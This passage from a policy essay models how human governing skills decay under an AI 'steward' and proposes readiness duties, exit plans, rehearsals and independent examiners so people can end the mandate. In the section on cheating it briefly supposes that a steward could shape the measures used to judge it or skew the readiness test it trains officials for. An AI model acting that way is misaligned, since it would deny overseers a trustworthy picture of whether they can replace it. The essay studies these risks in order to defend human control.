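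The model leaves out the cost of practice. If practice cost 1 unit a year, the country would spend 20 units over two terms to reduce the cost of leaving by 40. A country that left would come out 20 units ahead. A country that renewed would recover none of its spending, though it would keep a real choice, and politicians who expect renewal will be tempted to cut the practice budget.

### How far ahead voters look

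The result depends heavily on the ten-year horizon, because the transition loss occurs once while the benefits of self-government continue. At year 20, the loss would be 81 units, and the benefits would offset it in thirteen and a half years. Voters who counted twenty years of benefits would value a lapse at 120 units. That is more than the largest possible transition loss, so they would vote to leave however unprepared the country was.

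Delaying the lapse until year 30 doesn't help them either, because they lose another 60 units of self-government and the loss from the lapse itself rises to 92. In this model, dependence traps only people who look little more than one term ahead.

Real voters might well do that. The floods would come in the first few years, and someone whose house is flooded in the second year may not care how well the ministry will run in the fifteenth. Older voters would suffer the floods and might not live to see the benefit. Politicians would expect to lose the next election. But people sometimes accept long hardship for independence, and the model leaves out the pride or anger that leads them to do so.

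It also assumes that voters know R. If they can't tell whether a lapse would mean a loss of 20 units or 94, the average is still 57, but cautious voters may decide based on the worse figure. People who can't picture the fallback might therefore renew even when leaving would be worth it.

### Retirement

Officials also grow old. Suppose they have thirty-year careers, their ages are evenly spread when the mandate begins, and nobody trains new ones. A thirtieth of the original group retires each year, so half of the experienced officials have left after fifteen years and the last retire in year 30.

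This is enough to change the vote even if nobody forgets anything. The table shows how R and the transition cost change under different assumptions. Voters let the mandate lapse whenever the transition cost is below 60.

| Assumption | R at year 10 | Cost at year 10 | R at year 20 | Cost at year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R falls by 8% a year | 0.43 | 57 | 0.19 | 81 |
| R falls by 8% a year and practice adds 0.04 | 0.72 | 28 | 0.59 | 41 |
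| Officials retire but never forget | 0.67 | 33 | 0.33 | 67 |
| Officials retire, and those who stay lose 8% a year | 0.29 | 71 | 0.06 | 94 |

If retirement is the only source of loss, the break-even point comes in year 18. If officials also forget, renewal already wins at the first vote, although this calculation counts some of the loss twice if the 8% includes retirement.

Even if a country kept its existing engineers in perfect practice, it would still be in the third row. Recruits have to practice too, and learn the work well enough to teach the next recruits.

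At each step, the simulations in *The enrichment paradox* replace 2% of the population with newcomers, who start with the average skill of everyone already there. As the average falls, each group starts lower than the last. When newcomers instead started at a fixed level, half of full skill, the population still became dependent, but more slowly. Good schools would therefore delay dependence in this model but not prevent it.

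Its results on practice are also more pessimistic than the invented ones. With a very capable AI and no policy, average skill ends up at 0.16 on a scale where 1 is full skill. Making people work without AI one day in five raises this to 0.31, and three days in ten raises it to 0.42. If those numbers were values of R, one day in five would leave the transition cost at about 70, and voters would still renew. Three days in ten would lower it to about 58, just low enough for them to leave, but that is a lot of practice to ask of a government when the AI does the work better.

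### Sahoo's simulation

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate when governing capacity would be lost. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention make sudden crises look more urgent than slow dangers. Governments move money and staff to the latest crisis and lose the people who could plan ahead. Officials are then less able to make decisions themselves, so they hand more of them to AI.

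Two equations describe this:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δ × D(t) − α × U(t))

D(t) = f(S(t), 1/C(t))

C is people's capacity to contest and change what the AI recommends. D is the share of decisions the AI makes without human deliberation. U is 1 in a year when people don't use their capacity and 0 otherwise. S measures how strongly AI amplifies dramatic events. In the second equation, delegation rises when S rises or capacity falls. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so if the AI makes every decision and people don't use their capacity, they lose 17% of it a year and half of it in less than four years.

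Without safeguards, the simulation reaches a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Sahoo adds two standard safeguards, a register in which people can contest AI decisions and rules that reserve some attention for long-term problems. These delay the point of no return to between 25 and 35 years, though a chart in the same paper shows a smaller delay, from about 18 years to about 25. Protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38 years. Capacity recovers only under a much larger package of safeguards, which also reserves some decisions for people and limits how far economic trouble can spread into politics and culture.

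The conclusion that ordinary safeguards only delay the end is close to an assumption, because the first equation lets capacity fall or stay level but never rise, however much people train. The recovery under the larger package must therefore come from something in the simulation that the paper doesn't describe. The paper also gives no formula for f and no value for the point of no return, so nobody could use it to reproduce the dates.

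With different rates, the point of no return moves to between 8 and 12 years, or to between 40 and 50. Sahoo finds it reassuring that the endpoint is the same at every rate. But changing how fast a quantity falls can't show whether it might also rise. In the renewal model, a gain of 0.04 a year raised the long-run value of R from 0 to 0.5.

### Where the 8% and 9% come from

Sahoo cites twelve works for the two rates. The abstracts or summaries of six of them describe research on other subjects.

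The mismatch is clearest with prisons. Sahoo credits Donahue's 1989 book *Privatization Decision* with documenting that the UK Prison Service lost about 8% of its capability a year as private contractors took over. Donahue could not have measured this by 1989, because the first privately managed prison in modern Britain received its first prisoners in April 1992, as Bottomley and James recount in *From experiment to expansion*. The UK Parliament's *Private Prisons* lists none earlier in England and Wales.

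Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009) for the claim that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice. Their paper, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, is about remembering words for a short time, and it argues against the idea that people forget mainly because time passes.

The other works are no closer to government. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well people learn when an AI is likely to be wrong. Argote and Miron-Spektor (2011), in *Organizational Learning*, set out a theoretical framework for how organisations turn experience into knowledge. A supposed yearly loss of "adaptive capacity" comes from Barkema and Shvyrkov (2007), *Does top management team diversity promote or hamper foreign expansion?*, a study of management diversity and companies' expansion abroad. Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* is an odd source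 for how much an institution loses when staff change jobs, because it argues that corporate capitalism may already be a dangerous superintelligence. Any of these works might mention a rate in passing, but none set out to measure how fast a government loses the ability to govern.

Sahoo also mixes up monthly and yearly rates. The paper cites Bansal and colleagues for a loss of 10% to 15% a month in people's ability to correct an AI, then uses this to support a rate of 10% to 15% a year. A loss of 10% a month would compound to about 72% in a year.

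As a historical test, Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo puts the 2007 figure at about 86% of all federal spending, which would make the whole federal budget about $174 billion, when it was in the trillions. Even a correct figure would measure only spending, and an agency can lose its best people while its budget grows.

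Sahoo's dates therefore deserve almost no weight. The worry behind them may be right, since capacity people don't use probably declines. The 8% in the renewal model has no better basis than those dates, so the model can illustrate how a vote might change but can't predict when it would.

### How fast skills fade

Better evidence exists on individual skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement. People who stopped using such a skill lost half their accuracy gains after about six and a half months and half their speed gains after about 13. R in the renewal model takes more than eight years to halve, so the model may look far too optimistic.

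But those figures measure how much of the gains from initial training people lose. An engineer who has managed a river for twenty years has presumably learned the work much more thoroughly, and airline pilots seem to keep well-practised handling skills for a long time. A ministry also keeps some of its know-how in maps, manuals and laws, which don't fade in six months but do go out of date.

*The enrichment paradox* fits a separate rate of skill loss to each of several groups, and the rates vary widely. Pilots lose about 2.4% a year. The Polish colonoscopy doctors lose 2% a week, which would remove about two-thirds of their skill in a year if it continued. In the renewal model, R would reach the break-even point in about 38 years at the pilots' rate and in 46 weeks at the doctors' rate.

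Both rates are unreliable. The paper treats the 38% of pilots who failed certain tasks as if pilots in general had lost 38% of their skill, and the doctors may only have been looking less carefully, not losing skill. But no better figures for government exist, and the range from 46 weeks to 38 years covers almost any view of how urgent the problem is.

### Where the analogies break

The people in these cases depended on other people or on fairly simple machines. A superintelligent steward would differ from both, in ways that could make leaving harder or much easier.

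An AI steward could keep getting better. The Finnish program did the same job in its last year as in its first, and the High Representative never became a far wiser politician. If a steward improved every year, the 6-unit margin in favour of self-government could shrink and eventually turn negative. People would then have a good reason to renew, unrelated to lost skills. *The enrichment paradox* holds the AI's ability fixed, but predicts that letting it grow would speed up dependence, because people delegate more when the machine is further ahead of them.

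Improvement would also raise the transition cost. In the renewal model, a fully prepared country has no transition cost, but even the best human ministry might be unable to protect towns built on the flood plain since the steward took over. The ministry would also inherit procedures designed for a machine. Frimpong argues that categories and routines built around an AI system often stay in place after the system is gone, so new officials might spend years working with forms and priorities they don't understand.

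The fallback could also improve, though, if it includes AI tools from other developers. This may be the best reason to think the renewal model is too pessimistic, since the model counts only what people can do. But officials who can't work without those tools have partly exchanged one dependence for another, although the new one would be milder if several developers competed to supply the tools.

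Another difference is that there may be no outside experts to hire if stewards run every country's rivers. People could not count on help from neighbouring fields either. Sienicki and Sienicki note that AI may come to underpin finance, communications, logistics and medicine, so a lapse could require all of them to recover at once. *The enrichment paradox* also tests the hope that people freed from one skill will invest the time in another. This helps only while the AI is good at the first skill and poor at the second, because people lose both skills once it is good at both.

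Books and records would survive, and they might matter a great deal. In the same paper's simulations, recovery takes about 78 time steps when people have almost no basis for relearning, but 28 when they have a fairly good one. The paper therefore recommends protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

The last difference is a reason for optimism, because a steward could be a far better teacher than any authority in these cases. Belgium gained from keeping the Congolese untrained, and the Finnish firm's vendor was selling its advice. A steward that really wanted people to be able to replace it would have no motive to keep them dependent. It could give every trainee a private tutor, invent realistic floods for them to practise on, and rewrite its records so that people could use them.

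Suppose that at year 20 the steward offers to spend three years training its successors, which would raise R from 0.19 to 0.6. The loss from the transition would fall from 81 units to 40. Voters looking ten years ahead would count only seven years of self-government, worth 42 units, but that would still narrowly favor letting the mandate lapse. A good handover could therefore make ending the mandate a viable choice even after two decades of neglect, provided that voters believed the offer. They would have more reason to believe it if the law had required the steward to prove, before the vote, that it could teach.

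Some of the steward's methods may be impossible to teach. If it controls a river by weighing thousands of readings every second, no engineer can learn to do the same. People would have to learn a simpler, less effective method, and the steward might have to develop it for them because no person has ever run the river in its current state.

Teaching also can't supply everything a government needs. Trainees can practise negotiating in a simulator, but this doesn't give them a record of kept or broken promises with real farmers. In Somalia, years of practice at running departments did not settle whether the losers of an election would accept the result. Even if a steward explained that problem perfectly, people might find out only after the steward had gone whether they trusted one another enough to solve it.

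## Making human readiness a condition of the steward's mandate

A mandate could include a duty, like the one Italy had in Somalia, to keep people ready to take over the steward's work at an acceptable standard and within a set time.

Nobody seems to have published a complete proposal for making a governing AI's mandate conditional on human readiness. Rost requires that people be able to dissolve the system with the abilities they have, but doesn't require anyone to maintain the abilities people would need afterwards. Several other writers have proposed parts of a readiness duty.

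### Parts of a readiness duty

The nearest thing to a full proposal is *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026). Perez surveyed forty laws and policy documents on AI and found binding rules about stopping an AI system in only seven. Perez would add a duty on hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a "defined minimum" of essential services going when they lose their AI. The minimum would differ by sector, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep the water running. Any authority with the power to stop an AI system would also need a plan for acting without that system. According to Perez, neither the existing laws on continuity of service nor those on AI impose such a duty.

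Perez has temporary interruptions in mind. A hospital can get through a bad week on triage alone, but a country whose steward is permanently gone needs a minimum it can live with for years, or a plan for improving on it.

Sienicki and Sienicki recommend retaining expertise and keeping independent backups. They add that where people are losing control gradually, such measures may have to start long before anything goes wrong.

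To pay for this, Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority can change, which would keep a government from diverting the money in an emergency. Sahoo would also reserve some important decisions for people even where AI would decide better, because deliberation "atrophies through disuse". Sahoo accepts that both measures waste resources. The simulation behind them is weak, but the case for a protected budget doesn't depend on it, since the Finnish firm also neglected training while things were going well.

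Who has the skills also matters. A country could keep a few hundred superb engineers and still leave everyone else unable to question what those engineers do. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* therefore argues for spreading capacity among the people a system affects, the caseworkers and lawyers who help them, and the wider public and professions, rather than keeping it inside an "expert enclave". It adds that refusing an AI system means little unless people can rebuild the practice the system replaced.

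Frimpong has written a 13-step protocol for withdrawing an AI system. One step checks whether staff could still competently do the work they did before the system, using interviews, a review of the quality of their decisions, and a record of who can do what. This is the right check, but it happens when the system is already being withdrawn, and voters would need the results before deciding whether to renew a mandate. Frimpong also doubts that organisations would document their own failures voluntarily. Regulators or large customers would have to insist on it, and the law would have to protect people who reported problems in good faith.

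A more ambitious idea is to make human self-governance part of the steward's own aims. Its designers could treat growing dependence as a failure of alignment, and judge the steward partly by whether communities can settle their disputes and run their services without it. If this worked, the steward would look for teaching methods that no legislator had thought of. But voters would need a way to check that it was working, and a steward that got the aim slightly wrong might push work onto people who had good reasons not to want it. A readiness duty with an outside test would still be useful.

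### The exit plans that EU banks must keep

Banks in the European Union are already required by law to be able to leave the suppliers they depend on. The requirement is in Article 28 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which the European Union (2022) adopted to keep financial services running when technology fails. A bank must be able to end a contract without disrupting its business, breaking its regulatory obligations or giving clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to remove the services and its own data from the supplier. The plans must be documented and "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically".

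For technology that supports critical or important functions, a bank has to prepare for the supplier failing, the service deteriorating, and the contract ending in certain circumstances, as myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8* sets out. The law has applied since January 2025, and *The AI Resilience Gap* points out that it covers AI that supports a financial service.

EU officials also assess whether the largest suppliers let customers move their data and applications elsewhere, which customers need in order to use their right to leave. A supplier that refuses to hand over information, blocks an inspection or won't report what it has done about the officials' recommendations faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover. The penalty can run for at most six months, so the total is less than two days' turnover.

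There is little evidence on whether the exit plans work. *A Practitioner's Guide to IT Outsourcing*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, summarises data from firms' registers of their contracts. About 82% of critical or important outsourcing arrangements were difficult or impossible to replace with another supplier, and 95% of those were also difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. About 78% of the arrangements therefore had no easy way out. These figures suggest that many of the plans would be hard to carry out, but they don't show that the plans would fail, because a plan can make a difficult exit survivable.

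The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, is still investigating how well banks could manage without their outside suppliers. Its 2024 analysis counted 59,007 active outsourcing contracts, noted that banks' reliance on outsourcing was growing, and recommended monitoring whether banks could replace the services or bring them back in-house (ECB, 2024). For 2026 to 2028, it planned to look more closely at how well banks would cope with losing cloud services, according to Management Solutions' *Supervisory priorities ECB 2026-2028*. Nobody seems to have published how many banks have used a plan to leave a critical supplier, or how many such plans failed when banks tested them.

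The rule is still a useful model because it requires customers to prepare while the supplier is performing well. It also makes them responsible for being able to leave, and provides for separate supervision of the supplier. But a bank can comply by moving to another supplier, so it needn't employ anyone who could do the work by hand. A bank whose exit goes wrong also has regulators, competitors and a central bank around it, while a country leaving its steward might have none of these.

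### A sample clause for paying pensions

Suppose an AI steward pays state pensions in a country with 5 million pensioners, who receive €1,000 a month on average. Each month 25,000 people claim a pension for the first time, and a trained official can decide 100 claims a month. These numbers and those in the clause are invented.

| Part of the clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Fallback | Officials use payment software that follows fixed rules, on computers the steward doesn't control. They keep an offline copy of each month's payments |
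| Minimum standard | 99% of existing pensioners receive their money within three days of the due date. Officials decide 90% of new claims within 60 days and get at least 95% right |
| Takeover time | Existing pensioners' payments continue from the first day. Officials start deciding all new claims within 30 days |
| Staffing | 300 trained officials each spend a fifth of the year deciding real claims without the steward |
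| Yearly rehearsal | For one month, officials run everything in a region with a tenth of the pensioners |
| Examiner | An independent office sets the date, picks the officials by lot and marks the results |
| Failure | Officials practise more, then take over a growing share of claims. The steward gains no new powers until they pass |

The minimum standard is deliberately set below the steward's performance, since the steward might decide every claim in a second. It covers correctness as well as speed, because a payment system can run on time while paying the wrong amounts. *The AI Resilience Gap* recommends covering both for banks.

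On the first day, officials would repeat last month's payments. If 4% of pensioners die each year, about 16,700 of these payments would go to people who had died, costing roughly €17 million. The government could recover much of this from their estates. Paying first and checking later is a sensible way to lower the standard briefly, because a late pension can do more harm than an overpayment.

Other functions might need the opposite approach. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models organisations that lose an automated checker and have to find errors themselves. The organisation most exposed to this loss catches 21.5% of errors at the start of the interruption if it accepts false alarms on 5% of sound items, and 50.6% if it accepts them on 20%, with no change in its staff's skill. Accepting more false alarms would suit dam inspection, where checking a sound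 wall twice wastes only time, but would suit pensions badly, because each false alarm could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

If 250 officials each decide 100 claims a month, they keep pace with the 25,000 that arrive. But because they start 30 days late, they begin with a month's backlog and never clear it. If a tenth of them then fall ill or resign, the backlog grows by 2,500 claims a month, and after about eight months new claimants wait more than 60 days. With 300 officials, the initial backlog would be gone in five months.

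While the steward is in office, these officials would spend most of the year in other government jobs. At any time, about 60 of them would be deciding claims, handling 6,000 a month, or 24% of the total. This rotation follows the suggestion in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) that people in defence and aerospace should take regular turns working without AI, and that their unaided results should count as a measure of readiness, alongside the state of the equipment. An official who sees the steward's answer first isn't practising, so the steward should give advice only after the official has decided. It could then review each decision, correct it, and explain what went wrong.

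If each official costs €60,000 a year, the practice costs €3.6 million, compared with a pension bill of €60 billion. The software and the examiner would add to this cost, but pensions would still be one of the cheapest functions to keep in human hands.

A fifth of the year may not be enough practice. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work on to keep their skill from declining:

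h = γ / (φπ + γ)

Here γ is the rate at which people lose skill on cases they leave to the AI, φ is the rate at which they learn from cases the AI gets wrong, and π is the share of cases it gets wrong. If φ and γ are equal, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI is wrong in one case in ten, and on 99% when it is wrong in one in a hundred. The paper concludes that radiologists with a very good AI would have to read more than 90% of scans without relying on it. With a near-perfect steward, officials would have to do almost all the work themselves, so there would be little reason to have one.

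That result assumes that people learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. But an official who works out a pension from the documents surely learns something even if the steward would have reached the same figure. The paper also includes a version in which officials learn equally from every claim they decide. In that version π drops out of the formula, and deciding a fifth of the claims is enough if officials learn at least four times as much from each claim they decide as they forget with each one they skip. Nobody has measured this ratio for pensions. The rehearsal would show whether 300 officials with this much practice could do the job.

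### What rehearsals cost

In the pension rehearsal, some people would wait weeks for a decision the steward could have made at once, and a few would get the wrong amount for a while. The government could compensate them, but not a patient who dies because a human dispatcher sent the ambulance to the wrong street.

Suppose that yearly rehearsals of running an ambulance service without the steward cause four extra deaths a year, or 40 over a ten-year mandate, and that letting the mandate lapse would cause 1,000 more deaths without rehearsals than with them. On average, the rehearsals then save more lives than they take if the chance of a lapse at the end of the term is above 4%. The true threshold is lower, because the steward might also break down or have to be shut off in an emergency. But if voters are almost certain to renew the mandate, the rehearsals cause deaths to preserve an option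 that voters are very unlikely to use.

A supporter of the steward could fairly call this indefensible. One reply is that voters might be certain to renew the mandate only because nobody has practised governing without the steward. People also accept some danger for the sake of freedom elsewhere. Still, the 40 people who died wouldn't have chosen to give up their lives for everyone else, and a government should look hard for a safer way to practise before it asks people to accept that danger.

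There are several ways to test officials' readiness safely. Officials could use a simulator. They could also shadow the steward, recording what they would do before they see its decision, while only the steward's decision takes effect. An examiner could then compare the two decisions in thousands of real cases without endangering anyone. Officials could also rehearse live when mistakes matter least, such as in the dry season if they manage a river, much as airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on suitable flights. The steward could monitor these rehearsals and step in before anyone got hurt.

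Each safeguard leaves something untested. Shadowing can't show whether the police would clear a flood plain on an official's word. Practice in the dry season teaches little about floods. If the steward will always step in, officials may take risks they wouldn't take alone, and nobody learns how they'd cope without it. A reasonable compromise would be to use simulators and shadowing for most of the dangerous work and keep live rehearsals for what can't be tested any other way, such as whether the public and other agencies cooperate.

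Rehearsing one function at a time also fails to test how functions depend on each other. The pension officials might pass every year because the steward keeps the identity register, phone lines and banking system running during their test. If the mandate lapsed, the people running those services would be new to the job too. Every few years a region would need to rehearse several connected functions together, which would be expensive and unpopular.

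### Cheating, and who marks the test

Almost everyone involved could have a reason to cheat. A minister who wants a good result could send the best thirty officials to the test region, choose a quiet month or weaken the minimum standard. The clause makes the first two difficult by having the examiner set the date and draw the names by lot. It should also require a supermajority to change the standard. Otherwise a pensions minister could redefine a "correct" payment, much as Australian agencies could narrow their definition of core work.

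The examiner has to watch people work, because the ministry's training reports alone would not show whether its staff have kept their skills. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) finds a similar problem with insurance. Selling more insurance against harm from AI does not help identify which firms have kept their human skills unless insurers inspect how people work with the AI.

Making the examiner independent of the steward is harder. After ten years, the steward may hold all the records, run the statistics office and know more about pensions than anyone else. Rost observes that such a system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it, and might be the only one able to tell whether those measures capture what people care about. If the examiner needs the steward's help to mark the test, the result is weak evidence of whether people can manage without the steward.

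This is manageable for pensions. The examiner's staff could visit a thousand pensioners and ask whether the money came. They could also redo 400 claims by hand, which is enough to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%. Foreign pension officials could help, as outside observers did in Somalia. The task would be much harder for flood control, and it might be impossible for managing an economy, since a good decision can be followed by a bad year. A readiness test will be most reliable for routine work with clear right answers, where people probably had the least trouble to begin with.

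The steward would also influence the test if it trained the officials. It might teach them a method that works only with its own forecasts, or teach them to apply the pension rules without discussing whether the rules are fair. It could do this without intending any harm, just as a tutor who wants pupils to pass will teach what is in the test. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* lists setting goals, asking for reasons and contesting decisions among the abilities people need to keep, and a course on processing claims could leave out all three. A country could reduce the risk by having its universities write part of the syllabus and by training some officials without the steward.

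### Choosing the fallback

The clause gives officials software that follows fixed rules, which may seem old-fashioned for a country with a superintelligence. *The AI Resilience Gap* suggests something similar for a bank that has replaced its old rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If the bank keeps those rules up to date instead of scrapping them, it has a worse but workable alternative and can do without the model.

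A fallback with modern AI tools would perform much better, and for some functions it may be the only realistic choice, since no team of people can adjust a thousand river gates every minute. But an AI tool can become unavailable. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. As Perez recounts, the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the public one did not return worldwide until 1 July. A country outside the United States that had built its fallback on that model would have been without it for nearly three weeks because of another government's decision.

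A fallback tool may also be useless when people need it if it runs on the steward's data centres or on a model that shares the steward's flaws. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may rely on the infrastructure they are supposed to replace, and that the number of backups is a poor measure of their independence. Using an earlier version of the steward would be especially risky if people had let the mandate lapse because they no longer trusted the steward.

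Officials would depend even on a tool that never failed, though less so if several companies competed to supply it. That competition would be enough for many people, who want to be able to dismiss a ruler but don't particularly want to do calculations by hand.

Two standards would probably work best. Officials would have to keep a function going at a bare minimum without advanced AI, and at an ordinary standard with tools from at least two independent suppliers. For pensions, the bare minimum might be repeating last month's payments and deciding urgent claims. For the river, it might be opening the gates to fixed positions that keep the towns dry but waste a lot of water. If officials can't meet the bare minimum for a function, voters should know that before they first hand it to the steward.

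### When people fail the test

The hardest part of the clause to write is what happens if people don't meet the readiness requirement. The mandate could require them to be ready before the steward gives up power. As with Bosnia's 5+2 agenda, anyone who wanted the arrangement to continue could then keep the condition unmet, in this case by neglecting training or cutting its budget.

The mandate could instead end automatically if people fail to show that they are ready to take over. This would give the steward and its supporters a strong reason to prepare them. But if the preparation failed, power would return to people when they were least able to use it. Five million pensioners would depend on officials who had just shown that they couldn't pay them. Parliament would suspend the rule to prevent this, and because everyone would expect the suspension, the rule would do little to encourage preparation.

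So failing a rehearsal should neither keep the steward in power nor remove it. The vote should take place on its original date whatever the results, for much the same reason that the UN, in resolution 1514, refused to let poor preparation justify delaying independence. Failure should lead to steps that make people more ready before then.

The mildest response is to rehearse more often. This helps if the officials lacked practice, but not if the ministry has 180 trained officials instead of 300 or the steward's records are unreadable. It also means more claimants get bad service. It puts little burden on the steward's supporters, so it won't deter neglect by itself.

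Returning work in stages is more promising. After a failed test, the officials' share of new claims might rise from 24% to 48%, and then to 72% if they failed again. Each official would get two or three times as much practice, and the ministry would have to fill its vacancies to keep up. If a party tried to protect the steward by underfunding training, the steward would lose work. Italy also handed over Somalia's districts and departments in stages, years before it left, but on a schedule and not as a penalty.

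The drawback is that this gives more work to people who have just shown that they do it badly. If they get 10% of claims wrong, doubling their share from 6,000 to 12,000 a month raises mistakes from 600 to 1,200. That may be tolerable for pensions, because the steward can catch errors afterwards. Holding each decision for a few days before it takes effect would also help. Perez suggests such delays for the actions of AI agents, but they would work just as well for officials. For decisions that nobody can undo, such as opening a floodgate, the extra work should be limited to simulators and shadowing until the results improve.

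Officials might also fail on purpose. Some would like the jobs and authority that come with a larger share of the work, and opponents of the steward would welcome any result that took work away from it. The examiner could look for suspicious mistakes, but a clever saboteur would be hard to catch. Returning work in stages therefore favours human government. That bias is defensible in a system meant to keep human government possible, but some people would receive the wrong pensions because of it.

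Narrowing the steward's powers has the opposite strengths. The simplest version is a freeze, under which the steward can't take on any new function until people pass the test for those it already has. A freeze leaves existing services in place, so parliament could enforce it without causing a crisis. It would also slow the growth of dependence when people had fallen behind. But it delays whatever good the steward would have done in its new role. It also has no effect on a steward that already runs everything, so it should be in the mandate from the start.

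Another version would let the steward recommend decisions but require officials to make them. This might change very little, because officials who have just failed a test would probably approve whatever the steward drafted, as Ming emperors could approve the replies their secretaries proposed on slips of paper.

The penalties also have to fall on whoever caused the failure. A well-aligned steward may not care whether it keeps its powers, so threatening to remove them may not influence it. Usually the fault will lie with a government that didn't hire enough people, and DORA likewise makes the bank responsible for its own exit plan. The protected budget and the freeze would both constrain ministers. An examiner should be able to check the steward's own obligations directly, such as keeping records that a person can read, giving officials real cases to decide and staying out of the rehearsal.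 Officials who admit that they can't cope shouldn't lose pay or promotion over it, or the examiner will stop hearing about problems.

People might still be unready when the vote arrives. If the pension officials fail again in the tenth year, voters would at least have ten years of results and would know roughly how bad a lapse would be. They could let the mandate lapse with a two-year handover, during which the steward would keep working under the officials' orders and then stop on a fixed date. There would be pressure to extend the handover, as there was to postpone closing the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia. Requiring a supermajority for any extension would help, although a large enough majority could still choose to stay dependent.

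Voters could also decide on each function separately. They might take back pensions and schools, where people had passed, and renew the steward's authority over the rivers, where they had failed. This would spare them an all-or-nothing choice, and each successful handover would make the next one less frightening. But the functions that people found hardest to rehearse would stay with the steward longest, and those are likely to include the ones that give it the most power, such as electricity and defence. A country could take back its pensions, schools and courts and still be unable to refuse the steward because it controlled the power supply.
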